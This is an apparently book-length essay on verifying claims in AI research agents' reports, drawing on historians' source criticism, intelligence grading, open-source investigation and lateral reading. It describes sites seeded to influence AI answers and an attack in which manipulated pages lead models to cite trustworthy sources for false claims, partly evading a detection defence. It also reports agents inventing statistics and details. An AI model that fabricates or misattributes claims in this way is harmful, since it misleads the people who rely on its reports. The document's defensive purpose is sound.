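The evidence that AI systems are the intended readers is indirect but fairly strong. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, noted that every headline is a question much like those people ask chatbots, and that the site has an llms.txt file, which makes a website easier for language models to read. Piro also sells a service called AI Story Optimization, meant to shape how AI systems describe a client. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed three of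 the articles as entirely AI-written except for their bibliographies. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 others through another detector, GPTZero, which classed all of them as AI-written, 11 with high confidence.

The institute says on its "about" page that it leaves out names because a finding should be judged by its sources. This is partly reasonable, since a checker can look up the sources. But the articles don't link to them, and looking them up won't show which other sources the writer left out. Those omissions are hard to judge without knowing who wrote the article and who paid for it.

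An agent that summarises the body of an article may well leave out the note at the foot, so its user will see only the name of a think tank. The institute also publishes its own statistics. In a document the Justice Department received on August 7, the Hanover Institute (2026) counted 50 verdicts on contested questions in 19 of 36 explainer videos about the conflict, and gave its own study as the source. An agent could cite this count as independent research on the media.

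It is less clear whether such sites work. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes an earlier project for Israel led by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Parscale's team built nine websites and tested them on an imitation AI platform to see what it would pick up. When Axios questioned ChatGPT, the answers cited none of the nine. Four months later, Responsible Statecraft referred to an investigation by the news site Drop Site, which found that several chatbots used the sites, especially Copilot and Gemini.

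Other cases involve Russia. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow company. The files describe plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites aimed at search engines and AI systems. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* announced a ban on accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" whose website had papers and an index. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute listed real experts, including Council staff, who had never agreed to take part. The institute's posts reached few people, but an agent looking for papers on a narrow subject could still use its papers, however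 few people had read them. A checker would have uncovered the deception by emailing one of the listed experts.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that a developer can block a seeded site's address from an agent's search results, but has no such remedy once a model has been trained on the site's text. A claim that a model supplies from memory has no link and no address to block, which is another reason to treat uncited statements in a report as unsupported.

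### Removing a source to see whether the answer changes

Seeded pages appear in the reference list under their own names, but a false claim can also be credited to a legitimate source. Guo (2026) shows in *CiteShade* that one manipulated page among those a model reads can lead it to give a false answer and cite a different, trustworthy page, even when the correct evidence is also present.

A person who opens the cited page will notice that the claim isn't there, but won't learn where it came from. Guo's defence looks for the page that produced the answer.

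1. The model answers the question from all its sources.
2. A program removes one source and measures how much the model's probabilities for the words of the answer change. It does this for each source in turn.
3. If some other source had more influence than the cited one, the program flags the answer.
4. The program removes the most influential source, and the model answers again.

The influence of a source is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities with and without that source, summed over the words of the answer, excluding the citation. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The "causal citation gap" is the largest influence of any source minus the influence of the cited one. Suppose sources A, B and C have influences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the answer cites B. The gap is 0.8,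 which suggests that the answer relied mainly on A even though it cited B. If the answer had cited A, the gap would be zero. The program flags an answer when the gap exceeds a threshold set beforehand using unmanipulated answers.

Guo tried this on two sets of 100 questions, each with a different kind of manipulated page. In each set, 13 answers were false and credited to the wrong source. When the manipulation was crude, the defence caught 10 of the 13 and raised false alarms on 6.4 percent of the other answers that had citations. When the manipulated page read like ordinary reference prose, the defence caught six and raised false alarms on 15.2 percent. After the model answered again without the suspect source, three of the 13 cases remained in the set with crude manipulation and seven in the other. The model recovered the correct answer in about 40 percent of the flagged cases.

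The method works only if a model's honest citations usually point to the source that shaped the answer. For two models, they often did not, and Guo's only choices were a threshold that caught nothing or one that raised false alarms on 28 to 45 percent of answers. Both models tended to cite heavily, and the models that cited most were also the easiest to manipulate. An attacker who knows about the defence can partly work around it. When Guo adapted the manipulated pages to evade it, the cases that remained despite the defence rose from 7 to 12 in 100.

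The number of runs is another obstacle, because the program has to run the model once for every source and once more for the full set. The three sources in these tests took four runs, and a report with 40 sources would need 41. The program also needs the model's word probabilities, which users of a finished research product generally don't have. They can try a cruder version on the few claims that matter by giving the agent all but one of its sources and asking it to write the passage again.

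This test fails on copied claims unless the checker allows for copying. If the adviser withholds the shop's blog, the claim that cheap chargers cause half the fires is still in the AI-written guide, so the passage stays the same. The same happens if the adviser withholds only the guide. Each source looks unimportant when removed alone, as if the claim had plenty of other support. The adviser has to withhold both together, and the figure should then disappear from the report unless someone has investigated the chargers.

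## Tests historians apply to sources

A person who can't rerun an agent without one of its sources can still compare the sources with one another. Historians have long had to do this, because medieval writers often copied each other without admitting it, and forgers produced documents in other people's names. Their method, called source criticism, deals mainly with how an author could know something and whether two sources are independent. It also shows that confirming a source exists is not enough, because the document may be a forgery.

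Three works set out how historians test sources. In 1824 Leopold von Ranke published a history of Europe around 1500 with an appendix that criticised earlier historians in detail. Bernheim's *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode und der Geschichtsphilosophie* (1903), a German handbook first published later in the century, divides the method into two parts. Historians use external criticism to decide whether to admit a source as testimony at all, and internal criticism to decide whether the events in it really happened. Langlois and Seignobos (1904), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, the English edition of a French manual from 1898, turn both parts into questions that a historian can ask about any document.

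### Is the document genuine?

Historians use external criticism to establish who made a document, when, where and from what material. A signature isn't enough, because it can be forged. Langlois and Seignobos recall that the forger Vrain-Lucas offered a French scholar autographs of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, which the scholar believed were real.

Historians test a suspect document against what they know of its supposed time. Handwriting can give a latest possible date. If a poem survives in an eleventh-century hand, it can't be the work of Saint Bonaventura, who was born in 1221. Forgers also accidentally use words from their own period, or leave out the set phrases that genuine charters contain. Events help to date a text because the author must have written after the latest one mentioned, and probably before the next one the author would have wanted to include. Historians also look for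 mentions of the document elsewhere. If nobody quoted an old charter before the seventeenth century, and the only person who saw it then was a scholar convicted of fraud, it is probably modern.

The best-known forgery of this kind is the Donation of Constantine. In it, the Roman emperor Constantine describes how Sylvester, the bishop of Rome, cured him of leprosy, then places Sylvester above all other patriarchs and gives the papacy vast regions of his empire. A university web page, *Lorenzo Valla, Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, dates the text to the eighth century, roughly 400 years after Constantine died in 337. It passed as genuine for centuries and became a powerful weapon for the medieval papacy, according to a passage that Boba quotes in *La Donatio Constantini e L'oratio del Valla a Confronto*.

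The churchman Nicholas of Cusa was among the first to notice that the Donation of Constantine didn't fit with other documents. The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla later exposed it publicly as a forgery, in about 1439 or 1440 according to HistoryLab's *Discourse on the forgery of the alleged donation of constantine*.

Cusa's observation suggests a test anyone can use. An emperor who gave away much of his empire would have affected so many people that other records should mention the gift. Similarly, if an agent reports that a city has banned e-bike charging, there should be council minutes and local news coverage. If a checker searches for these and finds nothing, the claim is doubtful, however official the cited page looks.

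A forgery is still evidence of its forger's aims. The Donation of Constantine is worthless as a record of what Constantine did, but it is good evidence of what somebody four centuries later wanted people to believe about the papacy.

A checker can use evidence other than the printed date to help date a web page, much as historians use handwriting to help date old documents. If a public archive saved a copy of a page in June 2024, the page existed by then, whatever date is printed on it now. If a fire-safety bulletin dated March 2019 refers to a regulation passed in 2023, somebody wrote or changed the bulletin later, so the checker can't rely on its date.

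Suspicion can also go too far. Langlois and Seignobos mention Père Hardouin, who attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks, and they complain about scholars who declared genuine documents forged. GPT-5.2 similarly judged genuine references to be fake in the *CiteAudit* test.

### How shared errors reveal copying

Before printing, a text survived only if people copied it by hand, and each copyist made mistakes. Langlois and Seignobos imagine a work whose original is lost but which survives in 20 copies. In one passage, 18 copies have one wording and two have another. If 17 of the 18 derive from the remaining one, the 18 count as only one witness, so their number is no reason to prefer their wording.

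Historians work out who copied whom by comparing errors. Correct passages reveal little about where a copy came from, because two careful copyists will agree wherever both are right. But they are very unlikely to make the same mistakes in the same places by chance, so when two copies share mistakes, historians infer that one derives from the other or that both derive from a common ancestor. They can then draw a family tree of the copies, called a *stemma codicum*, and set aside any copy whose source survives.

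In the e-bike example, suppose the newspaper misspelled the fire chief's name and the safety charity's page has the same misspelling. If one writer in 500 would make that slip, two writers working independently would both make it about once in 250,000 cases. It is far more likely that the charity copied the newspaper, or that both used a press release with the name misspelled.

To tell which of two texts came first, the checker can look for a mistake in one that makes sense only as a misreading of the other. If the charity's page blamed "six batteries" for 20 fatal fires, that claim would look like a misreading of the newspaper's statement that batteries caused six of the 20.

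The same reasoning applies to separate accounts of an event. If three chroniclers agree, but two of them copied the third, historians count one witness. Fonck's *Wissenschaftliches Arbeiten* (1926) quotes Bernheim's psychological reason for this. Two people who see the same event never take in all of it the same way or describe it in quite the same words, apart from set phrases, so accounts that match closely must be connected. Fonck adds that the connection can be spoken as well as written. Two reporters at the same press conference could produce matching articles without reading each other's work.

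Shared errors can reveal copying even after a language model has reworded the text, because the model usually can't detect a wrong figure and so keeps it.

Langlois and Seignobos thought it inconceivable that several copyists would independently introduce exactly the same errors. But two websites could get the same false statement from the same language model without either copying the other. The shared error would still show that the statements have a common origin, so the checker should count them as one source.

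Perfect agreement is therefore a reason for caution. Langlois and Seignobos argue that agreement proves more when it covers only a few points in accounts that otherwise differ. Suppose an insurer's inspectors disagree with the fire department about when several of the fires started, but agree that batteries caused four of the 20. Their agreement is stronger evidence than the charity's exact match with the newspaper.

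The authors must also have worked separately, under different conditions and without shared interests or prejudices. Two runs of the same research agent don't meet this standard, and neither do two different agents that read the same pages.

Summaries of the method tend to omit this rule. Several websites list seven steps that they credit to Bernheim, Langlois and Seignobos, and the first is that historians can consider an event proved if all the sources agree. But Langlois and Seignobos warn readers not to draw that conclusion until they know that the accounts are independent. An agent that looked up the method online could find several pages that agree on a rule that Langlois and Seignobos reject.

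### Could the author know, and did the author have a reason to mislead?

Once a document has passed the external tests, Langlois and Seignobos ask what its author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether the author was right to believe it.

Historians first establish what a source's words mean, because meanings change. The Latin word *suffragium* meant a vote in classical times and help in the Middle Ages. Modern terms can be just as ambiguous. If one fire department counts electric scooter fires as "e-bike fires" and another doesn't, an agent that compares the two cities' totals will get a meaningless result.

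Ranke's best-known criticism was of Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine statesman who wrote a history of Italy from the early 1490s to 1534. Until the eighteenth century, many people thought the ideal historian was a general or statesman who had seen the events himself. Eskildsen (2019), in *Leopold Von Ranke (1795–1886)*, describes how Ranke undermined Guicciardini's reputation.

1. **The man.** Ranke began with Guicciardini's life and found a ruthless politician who served his patrons' interests.
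2. **What he could have seen.** Guicciardini was a child when his story begins. Ranke gave his account value as a source only from the 1510s, when he entered the service of the Medici family, and even then separated what he had witnessed from what others had told him.
3. **What he borrowed.** Ranke compared the book with earlier ones. The borrowed passages were useless as evidence of the events, but they showed how faithfully Guicciardini treated his sources.
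4. **What he changed.** The book contains speeches that looked authentic, and later historians had repeated them. Ranke showed that Guicciardini had taken them from other texts, inaccurately, and had made some of them up.

The source closest to an event is not always the most accurate, as Guicciardini's history shows. Ranke did prefer witnesses, and his preface, reprinted in *Leopold von Ranke, Excerpts from Selected Works*, lists memoirs, diaries, letters, ambassadors' reports and eyewitness accounts as the basis of his book. But closeness to an event only gives an author the chance to know about it. Langlois and Seignobos point out that people often write their memoirs many years later, when they have confused one memory with another, and that official minutes can be wrong about who was present. In the e-bike example, the fire chief spoke soon after the fires, but the later annual report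 was more accurate because investigators had had time to finish their work.

To judge whether an author might be dishonest, Langlois and Seignobos ask whether the author had something practical to gain, was loyal to a group, was vain, or wanted to please readers or tell a good story. They also ask whether the author had to follow an official form that didn't fit the facts. The shop that blames cheap chargers for half of all e-bike fires sells expensive ones, so it has a reason to exaggerate. If the same shop admitted that its own chargers had caused fires, that statement would deserve more trust because it would hurt sales. This test requires knowing what the author wanted. Charles IX of France falsely boasted that he had organised the Massacre of St Bartholomew, and a reader who didn't know his motive could mistake the boast for a confession.

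Honest authors make mistakes too. They may have had a poor view, been distracted or reported a total that no single person could observe. A general who describes his own battle mostly repeats what his officers told him, and the fire chief likewise depended on his investigators. Langlois and Seignobos also warn that people who have to fill in a form on a subject that doesn't interest them may guess or invent the details. Research agents behave similarly when they have too little material to fill an outline.

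Precise detail does not show that a source is reliable. It impresses inexperienced readers, but a careless or dishonest writer can supply it as easily as an honest one. TrajectoryKit's invented statistics, for instance, were often very precise.

### Does one false statement discredit the rest?

Historians don't agree on a single set of rules. Braw (2011), in *Original Knowledge and True Enlightenment*, observes that Ranke never wrote down specific rules. Torstendahl (2003), in *Fact, truth, and text*, finds major differences between three leading manuals, including Bernheim's and that of Langlois and Seignobos, and traces the differences to different theories of truth.

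Historians disagree about whether to judge a source as a whole or statement by statement, and the answer matters a great deal to anyone checking an agent's report. After Ranke caught Guicciardini inventing speeches, he no longer trusted him as a historian. Fonck thinks that if a text proves reliable wherever it can be compared with others, a historian may usually trust it on points that no other source covers. Langlois and Seignobos reject both inferences. They want historians to judge every statement separately, even when one sentence contains several. A bill of sale, for example, has a date, a place, a buyer, a seller, an object and a price, and any of these could be wrong while the others are right.

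The rule of judging each statement separately is safer for an agent's report. A single author's habits carry over from one page to the next, but a report combines material from dozens of pages by different authors, and several agents may have handled it. An accurate sentence about fires in one city is weak evidence that the next sentence is accurate, since that one may come from a shop's blog. Checking a sample of claims can show roughly how often the report is wrong, but not whether the particular claim the council is about to act on is right.

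The disagreement over which rule to use doesn't affect the more basic tests, such as checking whether a bulletin is forged or a figure is copied.

### The agent as a compiler

Langlois and Seignobos call a writer who passes on information from someone else a "mere agent of transmission". The historian then has to trace the information back from person to person until they reach an observer or can trace it no further.

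A research agent is in this position for almost everything it writes about the world, because it has never seen a fire or examined a charger. Its report should therefore count as no stronger evidence than the sources it leads to. If the newspaper's figure has a 31 percent chance of being right, repeating it in a well-written report does not raise that chance.

A good agent may reject some false claims along the way, as a careful newspaper does. But readers seldom know which claims it tested or how, and the error rates in current reports don't justify assuming it caught the false ones. If the agent found confirming evidence, it can cite that evidence for readers to weigh directly.

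*Flores historiarum* was perhaps the most popular English chronicle of the Middle Ages, but its compiler took nearly all of it from two earlier writers. Langlois and Seignobos conclude that such compilations are only as reliable as their sources, and that details the compiler added as decoration have no value as evidence. They praise editors in Germany and England who printed borrowed passages in small type and passages of unknown origin in larger type, so that readers could tell them apart.

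Research agents could use the same system. Most of a good report would be in small type, with each statement linked to the passage it came from. Anything in large type would be either the agent's own reasoning, which the reader can check, or a factual claim without a source, which the reader shouldn't rely on.

The rule that the agent's report has no weight of its own has two exceptions. First, if a source has disappeared, a copy may be the best evidence left. Historians sometimes reconstruct a lost chronicle from the works that borrowed from it, and the text an agent saved when it read a page can similarly stand in for the page if it is lost. The agent's summary of the page is a poorer substitute. Second, if the agent ran a calculation or a search itself, its log is a first-hand record of the result. A log with no results is good evidence that the search returned nothing, but not that nothing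 exists.

Langlois and Seignobos warn compilers against averaging sources that disagree. If one person says that two and two make four and another says five, the answer isn't four and a half. An agent that finds one count of six fatal battery fires and another of four shouldn't write "about five". It should first check that both counts cover the same months and the same kind of fire, and then find out which is better. Where only one source supports a claim, the report should name that source in the sentence. "The fire chief said that batteries caused six fatal fires" is accurate even if the chief was wrong.

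### Which tests a program can run

Some of these tests only require comparing texts and dates, which programs do well. Others depend on knowing how people behave and how a particular kind of fact becomes known.

| Test | A program can | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Find the earliest archived copy and look for references to later events | Whether a later edit changed the claim or only the layout |
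| First appearance | Sort the pages that contain the claim by date | Whether the earliest page found is really the origin |
| Copying | Compare wording, order of details and unusual errors | Whether an error is rare enough to show copying |
| Competence | Collect the author's job and earlier work | Whether the author could have known this particular fact |
| Motive | List owners, sponsors and products for sale | Whether those interests affected this statement |

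A language model can also produce possible answers for the right-hand column. It might correctly include the fact that the shop sells chargers, but its answer is another claim that needs checking, and it may be based on the same websites as the report.

The most practical objection to source criticism is that it takes too long. Langlois and Seignobos admit that nobody would have the patience to reconstruct every step between an event and a document. They reply that asking critical questions of a source becomes a habit, much as a fencer stops thinking about each movement, and that a trained historian can do it more than a hundred times a page.

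A council adviser with a 40-page report and a vote the next morning doesn't have a historian's training, but can save time by doing the tests in order. A program can first group the pages that copied one another and find the earliest page in each group. If ten links about chargers trace back to one shop's blog, the adviser only has to assess the shop's competence and motive once. If the blog gives no source for its figure, the adviser can leave the figure out without deciding whether the shop was lying or careless.

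## Standards from intelligence and open-source investigation

The council adviser can drop the claim about cheap chargers because nobody knows where it came from. Many other claims have some value but are uncertain, and the adviser has to tell the council how far to trust them. Intelligence services have long had this problem, because the officer who receives a report is seldom the person who acts on it. They use grades, fixed terms for probability and rules for citing sources. Open-source investigators, who work from material anyone can find, have added ways to save and test it.

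### One grade for the source, another for the claim

The Admiralty system began in British naval intelligence during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. It rates the source of each report with a letter, based on how often the source's earlier reports proved true, and the information with a number, based on how well it fits everything else that is known.

In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report was to be true if it carried only the letter or only the number. The table gives their average answers.

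| Source | Average | Information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | – | 6: cannot be judged | – |

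The grades F and 6, which are not the worst, mean that the grader has no basis for a judgment. This is usually the case with an unfamiliar website.

Suppose the adviser grades the claim that batteries caused six of the 20 fatal fires in the first half of the year. The newspaper got the figure from the fire chief, so the source is the fire department, which gets a B because its counts are usually accurate. The charity's page copied the newspaper and so provides no independent confirmation. The claim therefore can't get a 1, but it is plausible enough for a 2, which makes the full grade B2. When the annual report lowers the count to four, the old claim drops to a 5. The department keeps its B, since correcting its own figure is no reason to trust it less. A single combined grade would not show that only the claim's rating had changed.

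The agent's own sentence, "E-bike batteries now cause 30 percent of the city's fires", gets no grade because no source made that claim. The adviser should delete it.

The adviser also shouldn't give the agent the letter grade. A B for the agent would cover both the fire department's count and the anonymous cyclist's guess about chargers, although the guess deserves F6. An agent's reliability is also hard to measure, because it changes with the model, the instructions and the pages a search returns. The agent's error rate helps the adviser decide how many claims to check, but not whether the fire chief was right.

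British police use a scale that may suit agent-found claims better. The form in the College of Policing's *Intelligence report example (Appendix A)* (2026) has only three grades for the source: reliable, untested and not reliable. The first two grades for the information are "known directly to source" and "known indirectly to source but corroborated", so the grader has to work out how the source knew. The fire chief didn't examine the burnt buildings, so the chief's count can't get the top grade, however trustworthy the chief is.

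### How consistently officers use the grades

Trained people apply the grades unevenly. Samet describes a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of an Army field exercise, in which fewer than half of the reports carried both grades. Of those that did, 74 percent were B2, so the grades did little to help a reader choose between reports. The letter and number held matching positions on their scales, such as A1 or C3, in 87 percent of the reports with both grades, though some matching is natural because good sources tend to supply true information.

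In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave to sources and information with the school's answers. The officers differed from the school about 15 percent of the time on sources and 49 percent of the time on information. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to lead them to the right grade, did not improve the results.

Samet studied what readers take the grades to mean. The captains in the study were close to finishing a career course in military intelligence, and they did the main tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task they imagined that the enemy would attack one of two camps. They had a report for each camp, one with the better letter and the other with the better number, and had to decide which report was more likely to be right. They chose the report with the better number in 72 percent of cases in the first session and 78 percent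 in the second.

The captains agreed well on the order of the grades. When they gave a probability to each of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the average correlation between two captains' rankings was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The probabilities varied much more. "Possibly true" meant a 40 percent chance to one captain and 80 percent to another. The captains weren't always consistent with themselves either. In about a third of cases, a captain's choice between two reports did not match the probabilities he later gave them, or he gave both the same probability.

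These figures probably overstate the officers' performance, because Samet excluded 12 of the 49 who attended both sessions for giving some incoherent answers. But the sample is small, the study is half a century old, and not every result has held up. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), who tested small groups of intelligence analysts, did not find that the number counted for more than the letter.

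On average, the captains in Samet's study gave a report graded E1, from an unreliable source but "confirmed by other sources", about a 75 percent chance of being true. That is reasonable if the other sources are independent, but if they are copies, the estimate should stay near the 18 percent that the captains gave an unreliable source alone. Anyone who grades an AI agent's findings should therefore give a 1 only to claims confirmed by independent sources.

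Samet suggested replacing both grades with one probability, and 21 of the 37 captains favoured a single scale. The adviser would then lose the difference between B2 and B5. It seems better to keep both grades and add a probability and a one-sentence explanation, so that a reader who understands "possibly true" differently can still see what the grader meant.

### What US analysts must write about sources and doubt

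Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, require the agencies to explain their sources and doubts in sentences. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered citation wherever the text names a source or a judgment depends on one. The analyst should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form. For the e-bike figure, that rules out the charity and favours the fire department's report over the newspaper.

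The analyst also has to describe whatever affects a source's quality, such as its access to the facts, its motives, its age or the possibility of deception. A description of the newspaper article might read: "This is an interview with the city's fire chief, whose investigators examined the buildings. It covers six months and predates the annual report." A description this short would have prevented most of the errors in the agent's version.

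ODNI strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources for the whole report, including which sources matter most and which conflict. It discourages exhaustive lists, and analysts may not add background references merely to show how much they read. Many AI agents' reports include long lists of links and would not meet this standard.

Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers the reasoning. Analysts have to choose their words for likelihood from a fixed list:

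| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. A person who has tested a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance, while a person who knows nothing about two football teams might give each an even chance with very low confidence. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The adviser could write, "A ban is likely to reduce fatal fires. Our confidence in this is low, because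 we have good figures for only one year." The two ideas aren't completely separate, since someone who puts an event at 99 percent can hardly have low confidence in that judgment.

Analysts must also keep information, assumptions and judgments apart. For example, an analyst might have information that investigators blamed batteries for four fires, assume that next year will resemble this one, and judge that a ban would save lives. That judgment could be wrong if residents charged their bicycles in the stairwell instead. Under Directive 203, analysts should consider such alternatives and name developments that would change their minds. An agent can follow all these instructions in form and still write "low confidence" where the evidence doesn't support that label, so the adviser still has to compare the two.

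### Rules for AI-generated material

Directive 203 doesn't mention AI. In a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, McMahon (2024) calls for an update that clarifies who owns an analysis when AI has helped write it.

A newer US standard, 206-01, which ODNI issued in December 2024, does cover AI. In it, ODNI tells analysts how to cite generative AI systems and asks agencies to limit the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, according to Federal News Network. A summary by Pangea Research says the citation must contain enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed, because a different model version, prompt or setting can change the result. If a data provider is not the original source, such as a company that resells other people's data, the citation should state who created the data, where it is hosted and what the provider changed.

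Both rules apply to research agents, since they are AI tools and also pass on other people's information. The citation for the e-bike figure would need to name the fire department as the source and list the agent, with its version and prompt, as the route by which the figure arrived. Pangea Research describes the standard as treating AI tools as sources. This is consistent with not grading the agent, because a tool is the source only of claims it produces itself. A face-recognition system that matches two photographs is the source of that match, so its accuracy rate belongs in the citation. The fire chief remains the source of a number that an agent copies from him or her.

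A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the analyst needs to record the output as well as the model version and prompt.

More recent guidance is brief. In August 2026 the College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* introduced a ten-minute course on Microsoft Copilot, the assistant that had given West Midlands Police a false claim about a football match. The course tells officers to check the source, sense and impact of anything Copilot writes, and bars them from using it for evidence without specific approval. The check for sense is the weakest of the three, because a false claim can still be plausible. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. The Cipher Brief's *AI is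 speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* still lists as open questions how to validate AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to it.

### Saving a page so that others can check it

A web page can change or vanish after an agent reads it. Directive 206 requires agencies to keep a record of changeable sources for at least a year. War crimes investigators need stronger proof, because a court may ask years later whether someone altered a video. The UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022) for this kind of work.

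Under the protocol, an investigator who collects a web page should save its address, its source code, an image of the full page, any photographs or videos in it, and metadata such as the time a camera recorded. They should also record who collected the page, when, and from which computer, and then calculate a hash of each file.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. The common method SHA-256 always produces a 64-character code, whether the file is one word or a film. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. If the code computed today matches the one computed when the file was collected, the file has not changed since.

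The hash can't show what happened to the file before that day, so a bulletin that was already forged will still match its hash. The hash also offers little protection if someone can replace both the file and the recorded hash, so the investigator should store the hashes somewhere else. A fresh download of an unchanged article will often have a different hash because the advertisements or the date at the top have changed. To find out whether the article itself changed, a checker has to compare the text.

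The chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held a file and what they did with it. Investigators leave the original untouched and work on copies. If the chain for a video has a gap, somebody could have edited the video during that time, though it may still be genuine.

This is probably the easiest of the investigators' habits to transfer, because an agent could do nearly all of it automatically. The program that runs the agent already has each page in memory, so saving and hashing the page takes almost no extra computation. The log then provides the first part of the chain. The program will also repeat every step for every page, while a person collecting 100 pages by hand might skip some.

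### Tracing a missile launcher

The protocol divides verification into three kinds of analysis. Source analysis covers who posted an item and how they got it, technical analysis covers the file and its metadata, and content analysis covers what the item shows. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material, used this kind of evidence in *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014).

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Photographs and videos soon appeared online showing a Buk, a Russian-made missile launcher, travelling through nearby towns held by Russian-backed separatists. These images were useful only if they came from the right place and day.

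Online investigators used the background of one photograph to place it in the town of Torez. A shop's sign was visible, so they looked up the shop's address and compared the buildings with a video that a driver had filmed along the same street. They estimated the time of day from the shadows. Social networks usually strip the metadata from such pictures, but the time of posting still shows the latest a picture could have been taken.

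Bellingcat then looked for the same launcher elsewhere. In June 2014, people in several Russian towns had filmed a convoy that Bellingcat traced to the 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, from Kursk. One launcher in the convoy had the same damage to its side panels, the same paint marks and the same legible digits in a worn number as the launcher in Ukraine. Several dents in the same places are hard to explain as coincidence, as are shared errors in two manuscripts.

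In 2018, a separate international inquiry led by Dutch prosecutors reached the same conclusion, that the launcher belonged to that brigade. It also had witnesses, intercepted calls and forensic evidence. A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022. One success doesn't establish how often open-source investigators are right.

The published investigation is also easy to check, because a reader can put the two photographs side by side and look for the dents. Reports by agents could do the same by printing the source passage beside the claim and the older picture beside the new one. An agent can read shop signs and calculate the angle of the sun, and a person can confirm the result much faster than they could have found it.

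AI-generated images make content analysis less reliable. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human rights group WITNESS, argues that fabrication is getting easier and detection harder, and recommends more expertise in the context of each event. A forger can now add the right dents to a picture, but it is much harder to add them to a video that an archive saved before anybody knew the dents would matter.

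### Leaving the page to judge it

Most of what an agent cites comes from organisations the reader has never heard of. Professional fact-checkers assess an unfamiliar site by lateral reading, which means leaving the page almost at once and opening new tabs to find out what others say about its owner.

*Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2019) compared how ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged websites. One task used articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics, founded in 1930, has more than 60,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over the Academy's support for adoption by same-sex couples, has a few hundred. Both sites look professional, and the names are easy to confuse.

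All the fact-checkers judged the Academy the more reliable source, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did. The others mostly stayed on the page and studied its layout, references and tone, all of which the site's owner controls. Historians' training in source criticism didn't protect them, because they applied it to the document before finding out who had written it. The study is small and the tasks favour people who search, but real sites of this kind exist, such as the Hanover Institute.

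Later trials suggest that people can learn to read laterally quickly. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) had teachers in one city's high schools give six 50-minute lessons, then compared 271 of their students with 228 in ordinary classes. Those who had the lessons improved more at judging websites. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so some of the difference could come from the teachers. Brodsky and colleagues (2021) compared 136 college students who took a similar course with 94 who didn't. Those who took it were more likely to read laterally and to judge the information correctly.

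Searching can also make a false claim more believable. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked people to judge recent news articles, some of them false. In the first of five experiments, people told to search online were about 19 percent more likely to believe a false article than those who weren't. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned unreliable sites, and copying the article's headline into the search box tended to bring up such sites. A lateral reader instead searches for the organisation behind the article, adding words like "funding" or "criticism" that the organisation is unlikely to have used about itself.

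### When the other pages are machine-written

Saved copies, hashes and logs work equally well whoever wrote the page, but lateral reading and the grade "confirmed by other sources" assume that somebody else has looked into the matter separately. If a search for an unfamiliar institute returns three AI-written profiles that all draw on its "about" page, they repeat the institute's own claims without independently confirming them.

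New sites are especially hard to check. The Hanover Institute had been publishing for about a week before Politico reported on its Israeli sponsorship, and a lateral reader who searched the news that week might well have found nothing. The Justice Department's register of foreign agents would have been more useful, since it had received a filing within a day of the first reports.

Public registers, court records and company accounts are worth trying first because, although they can contain errors, a person usually has to sign them and may face a penalty for lying. Archived pages from before a dispute began are also useful, because nobody wrote them to influence it. An agent can search all of these if someone tells it to, and the adviser can then open the one relevant record.

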